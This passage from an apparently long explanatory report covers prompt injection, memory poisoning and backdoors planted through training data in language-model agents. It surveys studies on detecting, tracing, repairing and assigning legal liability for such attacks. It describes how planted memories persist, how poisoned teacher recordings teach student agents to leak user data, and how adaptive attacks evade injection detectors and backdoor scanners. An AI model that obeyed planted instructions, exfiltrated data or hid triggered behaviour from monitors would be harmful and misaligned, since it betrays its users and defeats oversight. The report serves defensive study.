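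The table gives the share of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. For the middle column, another model used feedback from trial runs to revise the planted text for each memory system. For the last column, the task sequences mixed four kinds of work, including banking and travel, and the memory had already taken in about 48 sessions of harmless conversation.

| Memory system | Ordinary planted text | Refined planted text | Mixed work after a long harmless history |
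|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

Mixing the work was enough to lower the figures in the last column, but the long history lowered them further in every system, because the planted note was one of many that could be placed in the context. A new user's nearly empty memory is therefore probably the easiest target. Low rates per task can still add up. With Memora, 45% of the sequences with a long history contained at least one task that ended as the attacker wanted.

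In mixed sequences without the long history, the effect faded over time in four of the five systems. In Letta it stayed at about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later, probably because Letta keeps a core set of notes permanently in the context. An agent that acts on a planted instruction may also save a record of what it did, and that record contains the instruction. With the refined text in A-MEM, about 63% of the retrievals that brought back poisoned notes included such copies, so deleting the original note would not have been enough to remove the instruction.

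### Companies that want to be remembered

Advertisers are already trying to plant lasting instructions in real assistants. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that its security researchers had spent 60 days reviewing AI-related links in email traffic and had found more than 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. The prompts sat behind links and buttons with labels such as "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the reader's own assistant with a prefilled message that asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft calls this "AI recommendation poisoning" and traced it to free tools that promise websites more visibility in AI answers.

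These numbers are counts of attempts. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or whether any recommendation changed as a result. It noted that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical.

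The prompts might work, since commercial promotion was among the easiest goals to plant in experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues. Those attacks used carefully refined wording, and the companies' requests were much cruder. However, the link puts the request in the user's own message, which an assistant has more reason to obey than a line in a document.

### When context becomes training data

A poisoned memory still affects only the context, and someone who finds all the copies can delete them. The effect can last much longer if a developer later trains a model on the manipulated sessions.

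The clearest experiments on how manipulated context outlasts a query use recordings of agents at work. Developers often have a strong "teacher" agent carry out thousands of tasks, then fine-tune a smaller "student" model on the recordings. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) placed injections in the tool results and web pages that a teacher would come across. When the teacher followed one and leaked a user's data to an outside server, the student learned from the recording to do the same, even though the attacker had never edited the training set directly.

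On customer-service tasks, 5% of the training recordings (200 of 4,000) were poisoned, and fine-tuning on them raised the rate at which the model followed the injection from 17% of tasks to 100%. On web-browsing tasks, 2.3% of the recordings were poisoned, and the rate rose from 41% to 91.65%, even though other models had screened the recordings for quality. Both fine-tuned models also became much better at their ordinary work, so a developer who checked only task scores would have seen an improvement.

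The student learned to obey one particular text, so the attacker has to show it that text again. This is easy for someone who controls a tool or page that the finished agent keeps using. The researchers also chose how often the teacher encountered an injection, and nobody knows how often this happens when developers collect real recordings. In a related test, they poisoned the customer-service data directly and then trained the model on clean tasks with reinforcement learning. The attack success rate fell only from 99.7% to 99.6%.

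Manipulated context can also outlast a query through user ratings. Many chatbots let people mark an answer as good or bad, and developers use some of these ratings in training. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who can only write prompts and rate answers. The user asks the model to pick at random between a true and a false statement, and gives a good rating whenever it picks the false one. The researchers used made-up facts about an imaginary animal, and trained a model with 7 billion weights on 200 such ratings mixed with 1,800 ordinary ones. In a multiple-choice test, the rate at which the model chose the false claim rose from 5% to 51%, or to 65% when the rated prompts had also contained the test question.

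The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With the original mix of ratings, it went back to saying that the animal did not exist. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were malicious, it repeated the false claim in 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to teach and appeared in 60% of the model's free-form solutions. Training with DPO instead had a smaller effect on the false facts, at 11% in multiple-choice questions and 5% in free answers. Hillel and colleagues did not test a commercial system, and a large developer may discard suspicious ratings or spread its training over far more users.

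For ordinary conversations, the danger is mostly conjecture. If a developer trains a model on saved chats, a manipulated answer becomes another example for the model to imitate, and a poisoned memory might produce the same bad answer in hundreds of chats. Each step is plausible, but none of these experiments tested all the steps together.

This route looks difficult for the email sorter. Suppose one injected email in fifty gets a false refund label, and the company retrains the sorter on its own decisions. The temporary worker probably needed at least 50 false labels, and a customer would have to send about 2,500 emails to get that many into the training data. The other 2,450 emails from the same address, correctly labelled, would teach the sorter the opposite. An attacker whose injections almost always worked would not have this problem.

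### From one answer to permanent weights

The table orders the cases roughly by how long the effect lasts, though a forgotten web page can outlast an assistant's memory. One text can also pass through several rows. For example, an email may mislead an agent, then be saved in its memory, and finally end up in recordings used to train the agent's successor.

| Where the manipulation sits | Whom it affects | What ends it |
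|---|---|---|
| One answer, such as a sorted email | One person | The answer itself |
| A conversation | One user | A new chat, unless something went into memory |
| A web page or shared document | Everyone whose assistant reads it | An edit, a deletion or a lower search ranking |
| A system prompt or fixed demonstrations | Every user of the application | A correction by the developer |
| A tool description | Everyone who connects the tool | Removing the tool or cleaning its description |
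| Long-term memory | Usually one user | Deleting every copy, or competition from other notes |
| Ratings or recordings kept for training | Nobody yet | Removal before the training run |
| Weights, after training on those ratings or recordings | Every user of the model | Further training, sometimes, or a new model |
| Weights, after poisoned pretraining, as in the agent that Hu and colleagues built | Every user of the model and of models built on it | Usually only a new model trained on clean data |

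## Can each attack be detected and undone?

Someone has to notice an attack before they can undo it by deleting a planted memory or retraining a poisoned model. They might notice it before it takes effect, while it is working, or afterwards. A poisoned document may sit in a training corpus for months, which gives the developer plenty of time to look for it among many millions of others. An injected email is easier to find because it is in the model's context, but the application has only a few seconds to recognise it.

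### Filtering the training data

Developers can try to filter out poisoned documents before training. They can accept losing some harmless documents too, because they already discard most of what they collect. The largest models that Souly and colleagues trained each used the equivalent of about 155 million documents. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones would remove about 1.5 million, which a developer could replace from the rest of the crawl.

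The difficulty is the poisoned documents that a filter misses. In those experiments, 250 were enough for the attack to work and 100 were not, so a filter has to bring the number down to about 100. An attacker who expects a filter can plant more.

| Documents planted | Share the filter must catch to leave 100 |
|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 2,500 | 96% |
| 25,000 | 99.6% |

Hu and colleagues therefore argue that filters need near-perfect recall, meaning they must catch almost every poisoned document. Filters can miss more documents when the behaviour is harder to implant. The agent backdoor, for example, barely worked with 2,500 poisoned documents. But if one poisoned document gets past a filter, thousands with the same wording probably will too.

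It is also unclear what a filter should look for, because the documents that worked best for Hu and colleagues were ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine software fix. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting web text before training would help against strange trigger strings but not much against planted opinions.

Developers can also favor trusted sources and give anonymous web text less weight, as Hu and colleagues suggest. This would hinder someone who posts comments in bulk, but it would do less against the expired domains and briefly altered Wikipedia articles that Carlini and colleagues studied, because those attacks exploit sources that developers already trust.

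Fine-tuning data is much easier to check because there is less of it. Suppose the email company has 5,000 labelled emails and the temporary worker falsified 50. If a colleague rechecks 500 of the emails at random, the chance of finding at least one false label is above 99%, and on average there will be five. But five errors in 500 may look like carelessness unless somebody sorts them by sender and sees that they all favour the same business partner.

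### What ordinary testing misses

Developers test a finished model for ability and safety before releasing it. These tests are poor at detecting backdoors, because a poisoned model behaves normally when the trigger is absent. The largest poisoned models that Hu and colleagues pretrained averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, slightly higher than the clean model's 58.3%. After post-training, the poisoned models got the first word of a terminal command right 67.2% of the time and the clean model 64.6%.

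Safety tests have the same weakness. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that the trigger can be as harmless-looking as the current year in a system prompt, so a model can pass standard evaluations and still contain harmful behaviour.

Finding a backdoor by testing possible triggers is impractical if the trigger is an arbitrary string. A small model may have a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows about 119 trillion three-token sequences. A tester who guessed the trigger could still miss the backdoor, because it may activate on only a small share of tries, as the rare-string backdoor in the command-line agent did.

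Scanning the model's files for viruses does not help either. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that malware in a model file is code that runs when someone loads the model, but a backdoor in the weights contains no such code.

### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

Researchers have therefore begun to look inside models. Many of their methods use activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as a text passes through its layers. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues built a simple detector, called a linear probe, for the models from *Sleeper Agents*. They took pairs of contrasting texts and used the difference in activations to choose a direction u. They then scored any new text x by

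⟨h(x), u⟩

where h(x) stands for the activations that x produces, and the brackets for how far these point along u. A high score was a sign that the model was about to misbehave, although the pairs contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes reached an AUROC above 99%, which means that a random text with the trigger scored higher than a random ordinary text more than 99% of the time.

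*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, gives a likely reason. Activations with and without the trigger formed two clusters so far apart that many directions would have separated them. Other backdoors may not leave such a wide gap, especially if an attacker trains the model to evade a known probe. A probe also gives a warning only when the trigger is in the context, so it can monitor a running system but cannot show before release that a model has no backdoor.

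*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, announced by Microsoft in February 2026, that is designed to recover the trigger itself. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner gets the model to output memorised text, collects strings that recur, and ranks them by how the model reacts. A real trigger produces characteristic patterns in the probabilities the model assigns to its next words and in its attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier words matter.

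The team tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors*, and it recovered working triggers for most backdoors that make a model write insecure code. With so small a sample, though, a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms. The method also works much better on fixed phrases than on triggers that vary with the situation. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports that an earlier attempt to recover triggers defined by their meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

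Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a backdoor into a model and found only weak evidence that it had memorised the poisoned examples. Their detection method, which doesn't depend on memorisation, takes a public model that they assume is clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 harmless prompts. The copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but isn't trained on the trigger, so the two models differ most on prompts near the hidden behaviour. One backdoor made a model quote Voldemort to users who gushed about Harry Potter, and the prompts with the largest differences pointed to that subject.

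Haselhorst and colleagues tested how well the method ranked 518 groups of prompts by closeness to the backdoor. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the method scored between 0.40 and 0.91 on eight backdoored models, while a random order scored between 0.17 and 0.31. The lowest score was for a trigger that was an arbitrary string. The test somewhat favored the method because the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain some.

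*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026) showed that an auditor can often read part of a trigger from a suspect model's weights without running the model. The method compares those weights with the base model's and ranks every token in the vocabulary, and one of the trigger's tokens often ranks first.

| Method | What the searcher must have | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
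| Activation probe | The weights and suitable contrasting texts | Find a backdoor while the trigger is absent |
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights | Reliably find variable triggers, or poison the model has not memorised |
| Activation matching | The weights, a clean model and varied test prompts | Name the exact trigger |
| Reading fine-tuned weights | The weights and a trusted base model | Find poison already in the base model |

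All four methods require the model's weights, so a company that rents a model through an online service can't use any of them. The last method would probably catch a dishonest supplier of fine-tuned models more easily than someone who poisoned the web. No method in the table has been tested on a frontier model that an outsider poisoned through its pretraining data, so a clean result is only weak evidence that a model hasn't been poisoned.

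### Catching an injection in seconds

Injected text has to be in the context to work, so an application can inspect and log everything the model is about to read. But it is hard to tell an attack from harmless text, especially when the check must run quickly on every query. Web pages often contain legitimate instructions, such as button labels and help text, and customers' emails often contain requests.

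*BrowseSafe++* includes a large test of detectors. Most of its injections come from real pages that a browsing agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026. The test pairs each attacked page with a copy that lacks the injection, so a detector cannot score well just by learning which topics or layouts attackers prefer. The table shows results for HTML pages. The share of attacks caught is calculated from the published scores.

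| Detector | Attacked pages caught | Clean pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4.0% |

BrowseSafe-Guard is a small model that the same team trained on pages from the benchmark, which gave it an advantage over general models that had only a written prompt. Its rate of false flags rose to 7.4% when the pages were in Markdown, a simpler text format. But it costs only about 18 cents per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models, which matters when every page needs a check.

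A model that can recognise an injection may still obey it. Across 15 models, 74% of the injections that a model followed during a task were ones the same model flagged when asked separately. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20% of pages, and GPT-5.5 did so on about 2%. A separate check before the task could therefore stop many of these attacks, even if the same model does both the check and the task.

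Notes for long-term memory can also be checked when they are saved. This is awkward in systems where a separate program writes the notes after the conversation, because the assistant has already read the malicious text by then. Pulipaka and colleagues found that some defences reduced the number of planted memories but were unreliable across models and against attackers who adapted.

### One correct alarm in 106

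How useful an alarm is depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose one text in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 95% of malicious texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million texts, it catches 95 of the 100 malicious ones. It also raises 9,999 false alarms, which is 1% of the other 999,900 texts. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms are correct, or about one in 106.

In general, if p is the share of malicious texts, c the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of harmless texts that it flags, then the share of correct alarms is

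p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

Catching every attack would barely change the share of alarms that are right, because that share depends almost entirely on f when p is tiny. If f fell from 1% to 0.01%, about half of the alarms would be right. With GPT-6 Astra's figures from the table, roughly one in 1,500 would be right.

Data collection for *BrowseSafe++* shows the same effect in a real product. The agent's classifier had flagged about 603,000 pages. The researchers added pages that matched suspicious wordings, removed duplicates and had three models vote on the rest, which left only 58,036 pages. Even if all of those had come from the classifier, at most about one in nine of its alarms would have been confirmed. Google's scan of Common Crawl had the same problem, since most of its raw matches were articles about prompt injection.

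If the email company receives 5,000 messages a day, the imaginary detector raises 50 false alarms daily and encounters a real attack every other day. Blocking every flagged email would annoy many honest customers. Letting the sorter read flagged emails but having a person approve any refund would annoy fewer of them. Even so, employees who see a hundred false alarms for every real one may stop looking closely.

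Filtering out harmless text by mistake does less harm when the text is training data than when it is input to a deployed model. A developer can discard a million harmless web pages without anyone noticing, but a customer will notice if a company discards their complaint.

### When attackers know about the detector

The figures above are for attackers who did not try to evade the detector. In *PromptSleuth*, Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025) tested eight published defences on a wider range of injections and found clear weaknesses in defences that had done well on their original tests. Those attacks were fixed in advance, but a real attacker can keep changing the text until something gets through.

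In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) revised attacks to get past 12 defences, most of which were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero. The revised attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of four injection detectors and 71% of the time against the fourth. The attacking program could see each detector's confidence score, which a real attacker often cannot. But competition participants also got past the detectors hundreds of times. Many of the successful texts read like ordinary workplace notes, so a detector strict enough to stop them would also have blocked many normal messages. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having, because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks.

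Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, defeated a cleverer detector. It tells a second model to repeat a secret word and ignore the suspicious text, then flags the text if the model doesn't repeat the word. The detector had worked almost perfectly on known attacks. But the second model reads the secret word and the attacker's text in the same context, so an attacker who knows about the check can write text that passes it. Against such text, the detection rate fell below 13% for six of the seven injected tasks and to 53.5% for the seventh.

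Newer defences have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports results for several defences on a small Qwen model. The most successful attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average when its text was fixed and 41.8% when the attacker could revise it.

Attackers who poison training data are in a weaker position here because they have to guess how developers will search for backdoors a year or two later. A dishonest supplier of finished models has more freedom. Haselhorst and colleagues simulated a supplier who knew their method and trained the backdoored model to resemble the clean one. This training could not hide the backdoor without weakening it. They tried only one kind of evasion, so others may work better.

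### Watching what the agent does

A defender who cannot reliably recognise a poisoned model or a malicious text can still check what an agent is about to do. Both attacks have to produce some harmful result, and when that result is an action, software outside the model can inspect it first. The check doesn't need to establish whether an attempt to send a file to an unknown address came from an injected email, a backdoor or a simple mistake.

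For example, the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted always ended in a command to download a script and run it. An application can refuse such commands, run them in an isolated environment, allow only commands on an approved list, or ask a person to confirm them. Hu and colleagues consider these measures more practical than relying on clean data, particularly when the trigger is an ordinary file path. Removing all such paths from an agent's input would make the agent much less useful.

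Checks in ordinary program code also can't be bypassed by persuasive text. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences in more than 20,000 attacks by an automated attacker trying to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that didn't fail was a filter in the application that inspected each answer before sending it, and it let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. However, the defenders knew exactly which secrets to look for, and a program can't so easily recognise bad advice or a slightly wrong summary.

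Checking actions also leaves a person with fewer decisions to make. An agent may read 200 pages to book one trip, and a person who could never review them all can still check the payment. This works only if the application shows the whole request and the person reads it.

Some harms involve no suspicious action. A model that prefers Citroën to Renault is only giving an opinion, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoning could teach a coding agent to add subtle flaws suited to each program it edits. Having another language model judge the actions helps in some of these cases, but Nasr and colleagues warn that attackers can fool the judge too.

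The email sorter is an easier case. The company could check every refund against its order records and require approval when there is no matching return. This would stop both the customer who manipulates an email and the partner whom the temporary worker favours, even if nobody discovers which attack took place.

### Tracing a bad answer to its source

When context-time manipulation succeeds, an investigator can often trace the bad answer to its source if the application kept a log. They can run the same query again with one suspicious passage removed and see whether the answer changes. Models answer with some randomness, so each version needs several runs, but this takes little work. The investigator may also be able to identify the passage's author through an email's sender or a web page's owner.

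Stored memories make tracing harder because they can remain long after the model read the text that caused them. If a poisoned note causes a model to send a message to the wrong address in June, the document that led to the note may be in a log from March. The investigator needs that log and a record of which session wrote each note. Companies may well have deleted the log by then, because logs contain customers' private messages.

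Removing text can also suggest the wrong cause. If the temporary worker has taught the sorter to treat one partner's mail as refunds, deleting the partner's address from an email corrects the label, but the address is an ordinary part of the message and the fault is in the training. A better test is to give the unchanged email to the original model, before the company's fine-tuning. If that model labels the email correctly and the sorter doesn't, the fine-tuning probably caused the error. The test is not conclusive, because an injection in the email could steer the sorter but not the original model.

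The equivalent experiment for training data is to retrain the model without the suspicious examples and compare the results. The email company could do this overnight. For a large model, each test would require a new pretraining run, and somebody would first have to find the suspicious examples among millions of documents. A trigger scanner could help find them. If it makes the model recite poisoned text, the developer can search the corpus for that text and find the pages it came from, but a customer without access to the corpus can't.

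### Repairing the damage

Once someone has found a malicious passage, removing it is usually quick. The developer can delete it from a document collection, block the website, or clear it from the agent's memory and records. Gavish writes that Google's office applications keep rules about links, tools and user confirmation in a central system, so the team can respond to a new attack by changing the configuration, which is faster than retraining a model. The fix may stop only that attack, and the attacker can write another one the same day.

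Poisoned training data changes a model's weights, so the attack can't be undone by deleting a passage from the context. Even knowing where a model recognises the trigger may not be enough to repair the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features responded reliably to the trigger, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Switching off other features, in the activations passed from layer to layer, stopped it in some cases.

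If the developer knows what the backdoor does, a little targeted training may be enough to remove it, as Souly and colleagues' results with 100 corrective examples suggest. Some methods try to remove backdoors without that knowledge. *BackFlush* (2026) starts with models whose backdoors worked 95–99% of the time. One version of its method reduced this to 1–4% but noticeably damaged the model's ordinary writing. Another reduced it to below 1% and kept the writing largely intact. The researchers had planted these backdoors themselves, so they knew which triggers to try afterwards. Someone repairing a model with an unknown backdoor would have no comparable way to confirm that it was gone.

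A developer who knows the trigger can also block it in the context instead of changing the weights. This is a reasonable emergency measure when the trigger is a rare string, but not when it is a common file path or a business partner's address.

Otherwise the only option left is to replace the model. If a product is built on a poisoned base model, its developer has to find another base that doesn't descend from the same weights, then repeat the fine-tuning and testing. The email company has much less to do, provided it still has its labelled archive and the model it started from. It can correct the partner's labels, fine-tune a fresh copy of that model and compare the new sorter with the old one on the partner's mail.

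## Who is responsible for preventing each attack and for the harm?

Suppose the sorter puts a false complaint in the refund queue and the company pays out €400. "Responsible" can describe whoever could have prevented the mistake, whoever had a legal duty to prevent it, or whoever bears the loss, and these may be three different parties. If poisoned pretraining data caused the mistake, perhaps only the model's developer could have kept the poison out. The law may still require the company using the model to guard against poisoning, and a contract may make that company bear the loss.

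The attacker is to blame, but often nobody can find them or collect money from them, so in practice the dispute is about who else is responsible.

### What each party controls

| Party | Malicious text in the context | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|
| Website owner | Can remove planted comments and hidden text | Can do so only before a crawler copies the page |
| Data supplier | Little, unless it also supplies documents that the model retrieves | Can vet its labellers and record who labelled what |
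| Model developer | Trains the model to ignore instructions in documents | Chooses and filters the pretraining and post-training data |
| Company that fine-tunes | Can strengthen or weaken what the developer trained in | Can check its own examples and choose the starting model |
| Company that deploys | Decides what the model reads and what its answers can set off | Can choose the model and check its actions |
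| User | Decides what to paste, open and approve | Almost nothing |

The parties also differ in what they can see. The company can find an injected email in its own logs, but the model's developer may never read it. The company cannot check the developer's pretraining corpus for poisoned documents.

In build (a), the company writes the prompt and decides what happens to an email once it has a label. The developer's training determines how readily the model obeys an instruction inside an email, and the company can do little about that except improve its prompt or switch models.

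In build (b), the company has more influence, because fine-tuning can undo some of the developer's work. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list the loss of safeguards among the risks of fine-tuning and recommend retesting safety afterwards. Only the company and any agency that supplied the temporary worker can check the labelled archive.

Build (c) starts from a base model, so its response to a strange email depends mostly on the company's own examples. The company can therefore hardly blame the developer for a successful injection. But the company has no more control over poisoned pretraining data than in the other builds.

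Website owners may be the attackers, like the companies that plant text in assistants' memories, or they may unknowingly host an attack that somebody else posted in a comment. Users often have less control than the table suggests because an application may ask them to approve an action without clearly showing the whole request, as Huang and colleagues found.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include certain uses in employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 15* page covers both kinds of attack. A high-risk system must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, its protection must include measures against data poisoning, "model poisoning" (tampering with pre-trained components) and inputs designed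 to make the model err.

The article does not mention prompt injection by name, but an injected email seems to be an input of that kind. The article also requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A sorter that learns from its own labels could create such a loop.

These duties fall mainly on the "provider", whoever develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A company that builds a sorter for its own use is therefore both provider and deployer. Sorting customer complaints is probably not a high-risk use, but filtering job applications is listed as one.

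The high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary of amendments to the Act, stand-alone systems in the listed areas must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems built into products that already have their own EU safety rules have until 2 August 2028.

The version of Article 25 that the European Union adopted in July 2026 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. The help must be enough for the provider to comply fully with the Act, judged by the generally acknowledged state of the art. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not.

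If a company turns another provider's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell it about known limitations and ways the system fails, and give it access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly prohibiting others from converting the system to high-risk use.

The Act's data rules may be less demanding for prompting than for fine-tuning. High-risk systems developed with techniques that involve training models must meet quality criteria for their training, validation and testing data, while other high-risk systems must meet them only for testing data. A company that only writes a prompt trains nothing itself, but the model it prompts was trained, so it is not obvious which rule would cover build (a).

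General-purpose models, such as the large language models under all three builds, have separate rules that began to apply in August 2025. Article 53 requires their developers to document the model, inform the companies that build on it and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 also requires adversarial testing, incident reporting and adequate cybersecurity for models that pose "systemic risk", generally the largest ones. Neither article names data poisoning. A summary of training content might reveal that a developer used web crawls, but it would not help anyone find 250 bad pages in them. According to ComplexDiscovery, a legal-technology publication, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, was still due to take on its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026 despite the delay for high-risk systems.

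### Who pays under Europe's product rules

The AI Act allows regulators to fine companies but gives victims no compensation. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), is more important for compensation. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects whether or not they were careless. It covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the original text, which would have left out products first sold on that day.

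The company could not claim for the €400 refund. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used only for professional purposes, or the loss of data that is not used for professional purposes. If an agent followed an injected instruction and deleted a customer's family photographs, the customer might have a claim.

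The injured person could bring the claim against several parties. Anyone who develops a product for their own use counts as a manufacturer, so the company that built the agent is one. The model's developer can also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component. The injured person can recover the full amount from either, and a contract that excludes liability does not affect the claim. The manufacturer's liability is not reduced because an attacker contributed to the damage, but it can be reduced if the injured person was careless.

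The customer would normally have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. This is hard for someone who has never seen the weights, so courts can order companies to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if a company refuses. Courts must also presume a defect or a causal link if the customer shows that it is likely but proving it is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

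A manufacturer has several possible defences, which work differently for the two attacks. The table applies the directive's wording to each. No court has tested these readings yet.

| Argument by a manufacturer | Malicious text in the context | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|
| The defect arose after release | Weak, since the text is new but the model's weakness is not | Fails if the poison was in the weights at release |
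| Nobody could have discovered the defect, given the science of the time | Weak, since developers have known about prompt injection for years | Plausible for a well-hidden backdoor |
| The fault lies in the design of the product that contains the component | The model supplier's best argument | Weak, if the planted behaviour would appear in any product |
| A third party attacked the system | Does not reduce liability | Does not reduce liability |

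The second row makes poisoning the harder case for a victim. A developer could argue that no available scanner would have found the backdoor in a model of that size. That argument is much weaker if a published method could have found it, as is sometimes true when the trigger is a rare string added during fine-tuning.

An injection victim will more likely have to argue about what "defective" means. The test is whether the product provides the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. So if attackers often break a developer's model, the developer could not lose solely because a rival's newer model resists them. However, a developer that hosts a model and can still update it remains liable for defects caused by a failure to provide updates needed for safety. A publisher whose customers download the weights may have no way to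 update their copies, so its control may end when it releases the model.

The directive leaves other losses, including the refund, to contracts and national law. The EU planned a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for trying again.

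### Proposals in the United States

The United States has no equivalent federal statute, so most claims would rely on state law. To prove negligence, a victim must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Lawfare, a legal publication, notes that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. Voluntary security checklists can therefore matter in court.

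Product liability is the other route. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that since influential guidance changed in 1998, American judges have generally weighed the risks of a product's design against its usefulness. This test is closer to negligence than to strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. Courts would probably apply it to a model prone to injection, or to an agent that pays refunds without any check.

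A poisoned model might be different, because a lawyer could compare it to food made with a contaminated ingredient. A product that differs from what its maker intended is usually said to have a manufacturing defect, and strict liability still applies to those defects. The analogy is uncertain, partly because every copy of a poisoned model has the same fault, as it would with a design defect.

Several proposals would change these rules, but none had become law by early December 2026:

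- *The SAFE AI Act.* Three members of the House of Representatives published an outline on 19 November. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes required safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. States could adopt stronger rules. According to the publication Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the discussion draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.
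- *The CLAIM Act.* In October, Semafor's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) reported on Representative Lori Trahan's draft, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when AI agents cause harm.
- *A Senate draft.* Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a plan by Senate negotiators for a duty of care on AI companies. It would override state AI laws.
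- *The AI LEAD Act.* According to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), this bill would class AI systems as products and make developers liable when a lack of reasonable care causes harm.

The SAFE AI Act's clause refers to "third parties", but the email company is the model developer's customer, so the clause might not cover the refund the company lost. The clause fits better where a hijacked agent damages a stranger's computer. Even then, lawyers could argue about whether an action is "unintended" when the attacker wanted it but the developer did not.

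A duty of reasonable care, like the one in the AI LEAD Act, would help victims of injection more than victims of poisoning. An expert can show that a developer skipped a well-known precaution against injected text, but a developer who filtered its training data carefully and still missed 250 poisoned documents may have met that duty.

The best-known decision about a deployed chatbot, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), involved no attack. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own words, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. By that reasoning, a deployer could not simply blame the software. If a stranger had manipulated the chatbot, however, the tribunal would also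 have had to consider whether the airline had taken reasonable precautions.

### Contracts, bug bounties and checklists

Between businesses, contracts often matter more than any of these laws. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their services "as is" under their standard commercial terms and generally capped liability at about a year's fees. For a sorter that costs little to run, a week of failures could cause more harm than that cap would cover.

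The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, goes further in a model bill for American states. It alleges that developers of the most advanced models routinely pass liability by contract to companies with little ability to test or protect the model. The institute wrote this to persuade legislators, but it matches what the company with the email sorter can and can't see. The bill would void any contract that obliges others to cover such a developer's liability.

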